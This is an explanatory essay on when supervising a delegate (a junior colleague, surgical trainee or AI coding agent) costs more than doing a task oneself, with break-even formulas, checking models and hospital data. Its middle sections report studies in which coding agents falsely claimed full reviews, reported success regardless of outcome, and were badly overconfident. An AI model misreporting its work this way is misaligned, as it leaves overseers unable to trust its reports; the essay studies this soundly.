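# When Supervising a Less Skilled Delegate Costs More Than Doing the Task

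## What delegation costs the supervisor

Delegation means handing a task to someone else while remaining responsible for the result. It often saves effort, but the supervisor still has to explain the task, monitor the work, check the result and fix any problems. Sometimes this takes longer than doing the task would have. Managers and programmers faced this problem long before they could delegate to AI systems, and it now comes up daily in software, where programmers hand much of their work to AI.

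A senior engineer who knows the code for a login service could fix a fault in it herself in an hour. She could also pass the job to a colleague who joined last week, or to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests its own code over many steps. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples. It describes such an agent as a language model that decides what to do next, plus a surrounding program that gives the model context and carries out its actions.

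The engineer is the supervisor, the person or model that hands over a task and is responsible for the result. The newcomer or the agent is the delegate, which carries the task out. The hour is the supervisor's own time, which is how long she would need to do the task alone to the same standard. In a trial of AI coding tools run by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, some developers said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If the agent's fix comes with tests and hers would not have, an hour is the wrong figure to compare it with, because it leaves out the time she would need to write them.

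### Briefing, monitoring, checking and repair

Supervision cost is the time the supervisor spends on these four activities.

Briefing a delegate means explaining the task, its context and the standard the result must meet, as when parents tell a new babysitter about a child's nut allergy. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on large software projects, wrote that each new worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan. Every worker needs all of this training, so the total grows in proportion to the number of workers. *LACY* (2026), a paper on introducing newcomers to unfamiliar code, similarly finds that mentoring passes on knowledge that documents miss, but an expert has to repeat it for every newcomer. The obvious way to save time is to brief less. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe how this happens by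 accident when an experienced person overestimates what a less experienced one knows and makes an under-specified request.

*Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) describes bug reports that unintentionally served as a bad briefing. Ruiz, who runs the drawing software company tldraw, had a script that used AI to turn his one-line notes about bugs into well-formed reports. Some of the reports described bugs that did not exist, and strangers then seem to have used their own AI tools to write and submit fixes for those bugs. His old one-line notes had done no harm, because they looked too careless for anyone to write a serious fix from them.

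The strangers sent their fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's code. A maintainer reads the changed lines, usually with help from automatic tests, and then merges the change into the code, asks for another version or closes the request. On public projects the whole exchange stays on record, so researchers who study supervision often use pull requests.

Monitoring means watching the work as it happens, whether by looking in occasionally or, with an AI agent, by approving each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that constant approval tires people until they consent without really looking. But the paper also argues that watching less shifts the work of verification rather than removing it. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, the system has to keep evidence along the way, and someone has to validate the result and undo any unwanted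 effects afterwards. A supervisor who spends less time monitoring can therefore end up spending more time checking.

Checking means finding out whether the output is acceptable, as when a manager reads an assistant's draft letter before signing it. The effort it takes depends heavily on the task. Tomašev and colleagues say that mathematical proofs and formal code verification allow automatic checking, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or a lot of expensive human labour.

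Surface features are a poor guide to the quality of delegated work. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,117 pull requests in which newcomers to popular projects took on issues that the maintainers had marked as suitable for beginners. Maintainers merged 53% of them, with the share falling from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025. None of the size of the change, the number of files or the length of the description distinguished the merged requests from the rest. The problem pull requests that Ruiz received also looked good and passed the automatic tests.

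The supervisor also cannot rely on the delegate to report whether it did the job. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents built on twelve models to review a set of files and compared each agent's final message with a log of its actions. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final message misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by failing to mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

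Repair is correcting or redoing output that fails the check, such as repainting a window frame that a helper smeared. The supervisor doesn't always have to do this personally. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, followed the main AI output in 627 tasks and found that 56.5% went through substantive revision. In three-quarters of those cases the AI made the revisions after human feedback, and in 19.2% a person edited the output directly. Giving feedback is probably quicker than rewriting, but it requires another short briefing and another check.

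### The basic account

Delegation saves the supervisor time when the four costs together come to less than own time:

saving = own time − (briefing + monitoring + checking + repair)

Suppose the engineer delegates her one-hour fix. She spends 10 minutes explaining it, 5 minutes checking progress, 20 minutes reviewing the result and 15 minutes getting a mistake corrected. That totals 50 minutes, so she saves 10. If the corrected version has another mistake that takes 15 more minutes to repair, she has spent 65 minutes on a 60-minute job, not counting the time to check the new version. If she instead gives up after the first review and does the whole job herself, she spends 35 minutes on supervision and 60 on the fix, or 95 in total.

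Ruiz says that once or twice he began cleaning up outsiders' AI-written pull requests, often by telling his own AI tool which existing components to use, and thought all the while that it would have been easier to have the tool write the change from scratch. He was comparing two delegations, one to a stranger with an AI tool and one to an AI tool that he briefed himself. He had knowledge of the project that the stranger lacked. When writing the code takes little effort, that knowledge is most of what a delegate can still contribute, so a delegate without it has less to offer.

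Small tasks are the least worth delegating, because the time needed to explain a task does not shrink in proportion to the task. If a five-minute fix takes ten minutes to explain, delegating it takes the supervisor longer than doing it, however good the delegate. Tomašev and colleagues call the combined burden of negotiating, contracting, verifying and deciding "delegation overhead". They infer a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks are better done directly.

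The engineer can easily calculate the sum once the work is done, but estimating it in advance is hard because the number of repair rounds is unknown. Theoretical models therefore use success rates and escaped errors, which are faults that pass the check and cause harm later. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for example, adds the expected cost of redoing work when the supervisor catches errors.

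The time the supervisor would have needed to do the task is also hard to measure, because nobody observes it once the task is delegated. In an analysis of its own staff's work with Claude Code, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output. On only 34 samples, the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates. An error of that size would hide a saving of 10 minutes on a 60-minute task.

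### Supervisor's hours, total cost and elapsed time

The account above covers only the supervisor's hours. Total cost also includes the delegate's wages, fees or computing costs. Elapsed time runs from when the task arises until an acceptable result is ready.

Delegation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose the newcomer needs four hours for the login fix and finishes the next morning. The engineer saves 10 minutes, but her employer pays for 4 hours and 50 minutes of work instead of one hour, and the fault stays open overnight. Delegating may still be sensible if the newcomer learns something. A coding agent might finish the same afternoon for a few dollars and still take 50 minutes of the engineer's time.

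Reported figures for a delegate's time and cost often leave out supervision. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than humans on tasks that both completed successfully. Two versions of one agent cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39 a task, compared with $24.79 for a human worker. The paper notes that people may still need to verify the agents' output. At a wage of $75 an hour, twenty minutes of verification costs $25, about as much as the human worker's fee, though the human's work would need some checking too.

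Delegation can also require little intervention without seeming to save time. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who browsed the web with an agent's help spent under half a minute intervening. But the agent was slow at every step, and when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, participants gave a neutral answer on average. *FilingLoop* (2026) tested agents that revise corporate disclosures, comparing a fixed system with one that evolved as it worked. The evolving system took longer per task (74.11 minutes against 71.85) but met more requirements per $100 (67.7 against 62.2).

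Brooks gives an example in which adding people saves no time. Three people have four months to do a job of twelve person-months, but the work planned for the first month takes them two. The manager then adds two people, and one of the experienced three spends a month training them. The training uses three person-months that nobody had planned for. At the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to finish it. The product is as late as if the manager had added nobody.

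AI agents widen the gap between elapsed time and the supervisor's hours, because the supervisor can do something else while the agent runs. Developers in METR's trial found it hard to report their time for this reason. METR's analysis of Claude Code logs instead added up ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that the scarce resource in software is shifting from the effort of writing it to human judgment. If so, the supervisor's hours are the measure to track, even where total cost looks low.

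### Weaker, differently calibrated and more expert delegates

A weaker delegate fails more often than the supervisor would, but she can plan for the failures if they occur where she expects them. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human failures are mostly predictable in this way. People make mistakes at the edges of what they know, one mistake in calculus tends to come with others, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Institutions have designed checks around these patterns, such as double-entry bookkeeping and counting the instruments after surgery. Schneier and Sanders say that language models instead make mistakes scattered across topics and state them as confidently as truths.

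The essay offers no measurements, and its claim about scatter may be too strong for current models. Researchers have since measured the part about confidence in terms of calibration, which is how well a delegate's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated delegate says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct.

Calibration can matter more to the supervisor than skill. A supervisor might delegate thirty tasks that each take 20 minutes to check and, if they fail, another 15 to repair. One delegate fails at ten of them but says which ten, so the supervisor checks and repairs only those, in 350 minutes. Another fails at just three but is equally sure of all thirty, so the supervisor has to check everything and spends 645 minutes, including repairs. No real delegate flags its failures perfectly, so the example exaggerates the difference,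 but the gap is wide enough that even quite imperfect flagging would still save the supervisor time.

Real agents have mostly resembled the second delegate, but with lower success rates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an engineer like the one above, who wants to know whether an agent will fix a login service. The fix fails, even though the estimated chance of success is 72% before the work starts, 78% midway and 92% once the fix is written. Another agent, told to look for problems, still estimates 85%.

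Over 100 programming tasks, agents reviewing finished fixes predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61% for three models, whose true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overestimate but did not eliminate it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar overconfidence halfway through long tasks, where agents' average confidence was 77% and their success rate 31%, so an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to when the supervisor should step in.

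The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old. Among newer models, calibration varies by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in its surest answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. Across the six developers, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

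*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason for such overconfidence. An agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Unlike broken code, code that runs properly but breaks company policy produces no error message, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

When a delegate is more expert than its supervisor, the supervisor has no way to judge the work. A client who hires a tax lawyer, for example, could not do the work to the same standard in any amount of time, so own time has no useful value and the sum above always favours delegating, even though the client cannot judge the result. The same AI system can be the expert in one part of a task and the weak delegate in another.

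Both problems may arise in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. One technique from this research is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some plans would hand much of the research to AI systems, and a good deal of it is the kind of open-ended work that takes the most effort to check.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether delegation is worthwhile comes from theoretical models, cost accounts in human organisations, experiments with crowd workers, randomised trials, workplace records, surveys, metered tests of agents and experiments on spotting errors. Models can show which quantities matter but cannot supply their values. METR (2026), which reports a survey of technical workers, describes the weaknesses of the empirical methods. Benchmarks are easy to repeat but lean towards tasks that are easy to grade,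 so they will tend to understate the effort of checking. Randomised trials control for more, but they are expensive and their results can be hard to apply to other work. Records of everyday use are plentiful, but people choose which tasks to give to AI. Surveys are cheap and can gather data from inside AI companies, but people in METR's early-2025 trial judged AI's effect on their own working time too favourably, by 40 percentage points on average. Accounts from surgery or offshore software measure actual spending, but the delegates in them are people, who make the kinds of mistakes that supervisors already know how to look for.

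## Theoretical models of when delegation pays

The simplest models of delegation replace the unknown repairs with a success rate and give the minimum rate at which delegation saves time on average.

### The break-even rule

Let T be own time, b the briefing time, c the checking time and p the chance that the output is acceptable. Suppose for now that the check never gets it wrong, and that the supervisor redoes every failed task from scratch. She spends b + c on every task, and another T on the share 1 − p that fail. Delegation pays when b + c + (1 − p)T is less than T, which simplifies to

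b + c < pT

The right-hand side is the work she can expect to avoid. Dividing by T gives the break-even success rate, (b + c)/T. For the engineer's 60-minute fix, with 10 minutes of briefing and 20 of checking, the break-even rate is 30/60, or 50%. Delegating saves her an average of 18 minutes per task if the delegate succeeds 80% of the time, but adds 6 minutes if it succeeds only 40% of the time. If briefing and checking together take longer than the task, delegating takes her more time at any success rate.

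Assuming that a failed fix must be redone from scratch often overstates the time delegation takes. If correcting a failed fix takes only 15 minutes, delegating takes 45 minutes even when every first attempt fails. But the assumption can also understate the time, since untangling someone else's bad fix sometimes takes longer than starting again.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. In their calculation, an expert reviews the model's output and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and review took 109, so the model must succeed about 27% of the time to break even. OpenAI's announcement had put the models at roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that reviewing and redoing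 reduce GPT-5's speedup to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. GPT-5 is now more than a year old and newer models should succeed more often, but Lijo calculates that even a perfect model could not exceed about 3.6 times if the expert still spent that long reviewing each output.

The calculation leaves out most of the work of briefing the model, because the test supplied the full context of each task. It also treats the model's win rate in blind comparisons with human experts as its success rate, even though losing outputs may still be good enough to use and winning ones may contain mistakes.

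### Trying again after a failure

Once an attempt has failed, the briefing time is gone whatever the supervisor does next. She can do the task herself in T minutes, or she can make another try that costs a, which covers a short follow-up instruction and another check. If that fails too, she still has T ahead of her. Another try is therefore worth making when

a < pT

When a is 20 minutes, another try is worthwhile at any success rate above one third, although a single attempt needed one half to be worth starting. Another try looks better because the engineer ignores the 10 minutes she has already spent, so she isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

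If p stays the same after every failure, so does this comparison, and if a second try is worthwhile, so is every later one. Success takes 1/p tries on average, so the expected total time is b + a/p. Being able to keep trying also makes delegation worth starting at lower success rates. At p = 0.45, making one try and redoing the task if it fails takes 63 minutes on average, while trying until one succeeds takes about 54.

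Failures usually have causes, though, and the cause is often still there on the next try. The delegate may not understand the login service at all. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for an agent searching for information that may not exist, and it works equally well for a delegate that may be incapable of the task. Let g be the share of tasks within the delegate's ability and s its chance of success on each try at one of those. After k failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is

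gs(1 − s)^k / (1 − g + g(1 − s)^k)

Suppose g is 0.7 and s is 0.8. The first try succeeds 56% of the time, so delegation is worth starting. The chance of success drops to 25% after one failure and to 7% after two. A second try would take 20 minutes of the engineer's time and save her 15 on average, so she should stop after the first failure and do the fix herself. If she wrongly treated the failures as independent, she would expect every further try to save 34 minutes and would keep delegating.

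After a failed attempt, changing the delegate or correcting the briefing can keep the next attempt from repeating the same error. Asking the same delegate again often won't, and majority voting among workers can also repeat an error when they share a misunderstanding.

The GDPval range also seems to depend on this. A success rate of about 38% would produce the lower speedup. Unlimited retries at that rate would produce roughly the higher one, but only if each retry is as likely to succeed as the first try.

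### Errors that pass the check

At a success rate of 0.8, the engineer's expected time is 10 + 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 minutes, compared with 60 if she does the fix herself. This assumes her check catches every error. Suppose instead that it catches 70% of them, that each missed error takes 900 minutes to deal with later, and that she leaves such an error in 2% of the tasks she does herself.

| Expected minutes per task | Delegating | Doing it herself |
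|---|---|---|
| Briefing and checking | 30 | 0 |
| Doing or redoing the task | 8.4 | 60 |
| Escaped errors | 56.5 | 18 |
| Total | about 95 | 78 |

In every 100 outputs, 20 are faulty. She catches and redoes 14 of them, occasionally adding a mistake of her own, and misses the other 6. Delegation now loses 17 minutes per task, but her timesheet would show it saving time. Before any error comes to light, she has spent only 38.4 minutes per task, less than with a perfect check, because she redoes fewer tasks.

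The time needed to fix an escaped error is usually a guess. Lijo suggests calculating the repair time at which the decision would change, by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors that escape per task. Here that is 21.6 minutes divided by 0.0428, or about 505 minutes. The engineer then only has to judge whether fixing an error in the login service would take more or less than about eight and a half hours. If it would take 900 minutes, she would need a check that catches about 80% of faults for delegation to break even.

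Lijo proposes estimating the extra errors through a blind audit of work finished with and without the AI tool. Comparing the tool's output with perfection would overstate those extra errors, since people let errors through too.

### Checking every item or a sample

Whether to check at all depends on the same quantities. Let f be the share of outputs with faults, d the share of faults that a check catches, and E the cost of an escaped error. Catching a fault replaces a loss of E with a redo of T, so checking an item pays when

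c < f × d × (E − T)

With the engineer's numbers, and ignoring her own mistakes, checking saves time overall when more than 3.4% of outputs are faulty. At 20%, a 20-minute check saves about 118 minutes on average. If every output has the same chance of being faulty, the same calculation applies to each one, so checking all of them above 3.4% and none below it takes less time than checking a random half.

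A supervisor checks a sample to learn the fault rate and to notice if it rises. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some threshold, the number of checks she needs, all finding no faults, is roughly 3 divided by the threshold. For a threshold of 3.4%, that is about 88 clean checks, or 29 hours of the engineer's time. Because the engineer's check misses 30% of faults, she would need about 125. The result applies only to that delegate on that kind of task, and she may have to start again with a new version of the model.

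Outputs differ in how likely they are to be wrong, so it makes sense to check some and not others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. This policy depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, so it would work badly with the overconfident coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

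Lijo also models a check of variable length, in which the chance that a fault remains hidden falls steadily the longer someone looks. The supervisor should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. If finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, she should stop when the chance that a fault remains has dropped to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. That threshold is the same for every delegate. She reaches it sooner with a better one, but just as many errors escape unless the delegate is so reliable that she doesn't check at all. In this model, faster checking improves quality, while a more accurate delegate mostly saves time.

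Trusting the delegate too much wastes a lot of time, and the loss is hard to notice. In the same example, a supervisor who believes the fault rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of measured time per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the effects of the extra errors are counted. A supervisor who overestimates the fault rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written company briefs against official filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything, roughly where the costs broke even. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People might respond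 differently. Some of the model's neater results also disappear if faults become harder or easier to find as the search goes on, but the model still predicts that too much trust makes work faster and worse.

### Recovering the cost of training

Training a delegate takes the supervisor's time once and then saves her a little on each task. If training takes F minutes and each delegated task saves S minutes, she saves time overall only if she delegates more than F/S tasks. For example, if training takes ten hours and each task saves 18 minutes, she recovers the training time on the 34th task. If the delegate leaves after 20 tasks, the supervisor has lost four hours overall.

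The right value of S depends on what she would have done otherwise. If the delegate already succeeded 60% of the time and training raises that to 80%, the improvement saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes per task, and ten hours of training takes 50 tasks to recover. For an AI system that remembers nothing between tasks, the nearest equivalent to training is a written guide. A guide that takes three hours to write and cuts briefing from 10 minutes to 2 recovers that time after 23 tasks. But if escaped errors make each delegated task a loss, as in the 95-against-78 example, repeating the task never recovers the training time unless the training also reduces the errors.

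### How many delegates one manager can serve

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) extends the analysis from a supervisor with one delegate to a whole organisation. In the model, learning takes resources, as does finding someone who knows the answer to a problem. The efficient arrangement is a hierarchy in which workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the exceptions to specialists who have learned the harder ones.

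Take the time a delegate spends on one problem as the unit. If delegates pass up a share u of their problems and each one takes the manager h units, a delegate uses hu of the manager's time, so one manager can serve

1/(hu)

delegates. With h = 0.2 and u = 0.5, that is 10. If the delegates learn more and pass up only a tenth of their problems, one manager can serve 50.

This arithmetic assumes that delegates know which problems they can't solve, so the manager never looks at the rest. If delegates sometimes fail without realising it, someone has to check the work they don't pass up. Suppose checking every output takes 0.1 of the manager's time per delegate. Questions take another 0.1, so one manager can serve only 5 delegates.

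Improving the delegates helps much less when the manager must also check their work. If they pass up a tenth of their problems instead of half, the number a manager can supervise rises from 5 to about 8, compared with 10 to 50 without checking. Even if they never asked anything, the manager could supervise only 10. For AI agents that report success whether or not they have succeeded, the time needed to check their work is probably a better guide to how many a person can supervise than the number of questions they ask.

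### When agents should ask a busy person

The formula 1/(hu) uses averages. A manager with ten delegates and exactly enough time for their questions will sometimes get three questions at once and leave two delegates waiting. Wang and colleagues study how AI agents should behave in this situation. Each agent in their model lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person, or continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each search, interruption, answer and delay carries a penalty.

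An agent with nothing else to do should search for an answer until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask a person. In one example, it should ask immediately if interrupting the person is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, and after three failed searches if an interruption is as bad as eight periods. An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In another example, one extra unit of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

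No priority score calculated for each task separately gives the best order for answering questions in every case. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the information it needs in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the person free for C.

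Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical with many tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation based on how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and it cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with simple rules such as always asking. They also tested it with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searching was costly, it cut costs by 11.2% compared with a policy that ignored competition for the person's time, though this test covered only ten sets of tasks and the result varied widely.

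In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, and agents never act on a guess. The purchasing agents also made no mistakes, but their documents were designed to make the right answer clear. The model can therefore help with understanding the briefing that continues during a task, but it doesn't cover the effort of checking at the end or agents that don't notice they are missing something.

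### Paying people to stay vigilant

A supervisor who bears the consequences of missed errors has a reason to check for them, but an employee paid to check may not if the employer can't see how carefully they look. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how a more accurate AI system can weaken people's incentive to make an effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School later studied what it costs an employer to restore that incentive.

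Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort and always finds any error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, it has to be at least $500. Nearly all outputs are correct at that rate, so the employer pays the bonus almost every time.

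Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, keeping effort above any fixed level costs at least a constant divided by the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes that reward only accuracy may slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures with nobody checking, or even choosing a less reliable AI system that keeps its reviewers alert. Yin and colleagues suggest that the employer plant tasks with deliberately wrong AI answers and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of tasks are plants, a $100 bonus is enough to justify the $5 of effort, however rare real errors are. The expected cost is about $5 per task, plus the cost of making the plants. In simulations on survey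 and protein data, a system built around this idea cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%.

Those simulations assumed a relationship between pay and effort, so they don't show how real reviewers would behave. The remedy also requires planted errors that reviewers can't distinguish from real ones. The theorems assume that pay can't be negative. An employer who could fine reviewers $500 for each missed error would not need to pay enormous bonuses, though few people would accept such a job. The model also omits professional pride and the fear of dismissal. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection quicker and easier, which would reduce the $5 in the example and every payment that depends on it.

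### Delegates with different values

All these models assume that the supervisor and delegate agree on what a good result is. They also work poorly when the supervisor couldn't do the task herself, as with the tax lawyer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares outcomes instead of hours. In its model, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match the supervisor's, and its reach, meaning which options and problems it has access to. The supervisor may be uncertain about all of these.

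A supervisor would be willing to hand any decision to a delegate only under very strict conditions. If they share the same values, she must trust the delegate's expectations completely. When she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect that too. If their values may differ, she must also agree with its preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. For a limited set of decisions, she can tolerate more disagreement if the delegate is accurate enough or has better options.

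In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob has better information because he has seen one of the amounts that is not in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, which distorts his choices. If Bob decides, Alice gets about 1.92 on average over the twelve equally likely cases, slightly less than if she decides herself, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different values.

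Whether delegation is worthwhile can depend on which options each person can reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two good boxes that Alice can't. The average payoff per box is about 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob, so she would still do better by delegating if he charged her a fee of 1 each time.

The paper's scoring method is less convincing when it includes a fee. Alice faces a box worth −$400, $25, $100 or $225, which she would leave shut, and the method recommends paying Bob $50 to decide. A case-by-case calculation shows that she would lose about $2 on average even if she paid only when Bob opened the box, whereas leaving it shut costs her nothing. The method credits Bob with the losses he avoids and adds the fee to those losses.

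Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are perfectly rational, and their scoring method covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble. They argue that unrestricted delegation would be even harder to justify with real AI systems, whose values are harder to discern. The model leaves out the time spent on briefing and checking, and it provides no way to measure how well a particular system's values match its supervisor's. Alice could learn this by letting Bob decide repeatedly and watching the results, but Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

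## Cost accounts from surgery, apprenticeships and offshore software

The models above require estimates of the cost of briefing, monitoring, checking and repair. Hospitals, employers of apprentices and companies that send software work abroad have all had reason to measure these costs. Their delegates are people who are either less skilled than the supervisor or less familiar with the supervisor's business.

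### Operating with trainees

In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) does part of an operation while the attending surgeon, who is fully qualified and responsible for the operation, usually stays in the room. The attending can't leave to do something else, so the length of the operation includes nearly all the time spent supervising.

*The Impact of Resident Involvement on Surgery for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Dones, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 operations that one surgeon performed to lift pelvic organs that had dropped out of place. At one hospital, residents new to this kind of surgery assisted. At another, the surgeon always worked with the same physician assistant, a non-doctor clinician with more than 15 years of experience. Operations averaged 187.5 minutes with residents and 155.7 with the physician assistant. Adjusting for the type of surgery,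 the patient's body mass index and two additional procedures widened the gap from 32 minutes to 49, making operations with residents about 30% longer.

The hospital alone determined who assisted, so surgeons couldn't make trainees look faster than they are by keeping the hard cases for themselves, as they often do. But for the same reason, any other difference between the two hospitals, such as slower theatre staff, counts as an effect of the residents. The 49 minutes are also the time added by replacing a very good assistant with a beginner, and the surgeon might have been slower working alone than with the physician assistant. An earlier study with a similar design found 34 extra minutes with fellows, who have finished their residency and are training further. That fits the idea that a more skilled trainee takes up less of the surgeon's time.

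Dones and colleagues conclude that residents did not increase complications, but their study was too small to show this. They calculate that they would have needed 373 patients to detect a difference. Complications followed 24.7% of operations with residents and 9.7% of those with the physician assistant. The one bladder injury, both bowel injuries and all four switches to open surgery happened with residents. Since residents assisted at 71% of the operations, seven independent events would all happen with residents about 9% of the time by chance. This is weak evidence of harm, though a bowel injury would matter far more than 49 minutes.

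Schmidt, Rosin and colleagues (2025), in *Longer operative times but equally safe*, show how much the choice of cases can affect a comparison of operating times. They studied 580 keyhole operations at a hospital in Mainz for early-stage endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. In the raw data, trainees were slightly faster than attending surgeons, at 56.4 minutes against 59.8. But the attendings had more patients with deep growths and more with stage II disease, the more advanced of the two stages in the study. When Schmidt and colleagues matched patients on the extent of disease and the procedures they needed, trainees took 5.27 minutes longer, or 10.5%. Matching corrects only for what the hospital recorded, so if attendings also took cases that looked harder for other reasons, the true gap is larger.

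These trainees were the main surgeons, yet they added far less time than the residents in the prolapse study, probably because they had learned more before they started. Residents in Mainz usually spend years assisting and perform their first operations as main surgeon in their fifth year, often on early-stage cases like these. The trainees' patients had no more complications than the attendings' patients. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a supervisor watching a trainee considers each cut more carefully than an expert working alone, so some of the extra time may improve the quality of the surgery.

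The largest percentage gap comes from the weakest comparison. *The impact of resident involvement and postgraduate year on head and neck* (Bentan, Mastoloni and colleagues, 2025) used a national database to study 975 American operations for sleep apnoea from 2005 to 2012. Attending surgeons took an average of 53.6 minutes alone, 94.0 with junior residents and 90.2 with senior ones. These averages are unadjusted, but the patients were similar in age and weight and the operations had similar complexity scores, so harder cases probably don't explain a gap of 40 minutes. However, residents work in teaching hospitals, where operations may take longer for other reasons. Operations with senior residents were also only 3.8 minutes shorter than those with juniors, a smaller difference than one would expect if inexperience caused the whole delay, though senior residents may do more of the operation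 themselves.

The surgeon's time is only part of the cost, because the rest of the team has to wait too. Su and Lee (2020) report in *The Cost and Educational Experience of Treating Supracondylar Humerus Fractures* that a children's hospital charged $23 a minute for the operating room and $13 a minute for anaesthesia. At those rates, 49 extra minutes would add about $1,760 to the bill, although the rates are for a different operation and are charges rather than the hospital's actual costs.

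Su and Lee also asked seven attending surgeons how much time teaching adds when they pin a child's broken elbow. Six said that a junior resident who had never done the operation added ten minutes or more. For a junior who had done at least three with the same surgeon, four reported no extra time and two reported five minutes. If they are right, supervisors soon recover the time they spend on training.

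These are estimates, though, and the recorded times in the same paper don't clearly support them. Across 51 operations, anaesthesia lasted 56.4 minutes on average with junior residents and 64.1 with senior ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Times varied more between attending surgeons, whose averages ranged from 45.8 to 78.3 minutes. Part of what a resident learns in three cases may therefore be one surgeon's habits, which are less useful with the next surgeon. Of the 22 residents, 21 thought they would learn better if every attending did the operation the same way.

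Three cases are also unlikely to be enough for longer operations. Dones and colleagues cite research in which operating times fell after about 15 to 30 cases. Residents typically spend four to eight weeks on a rotation, so a surgeon may have to start training a new resident before the last one has stopped making operations longer.

### What apprentices cost and produce

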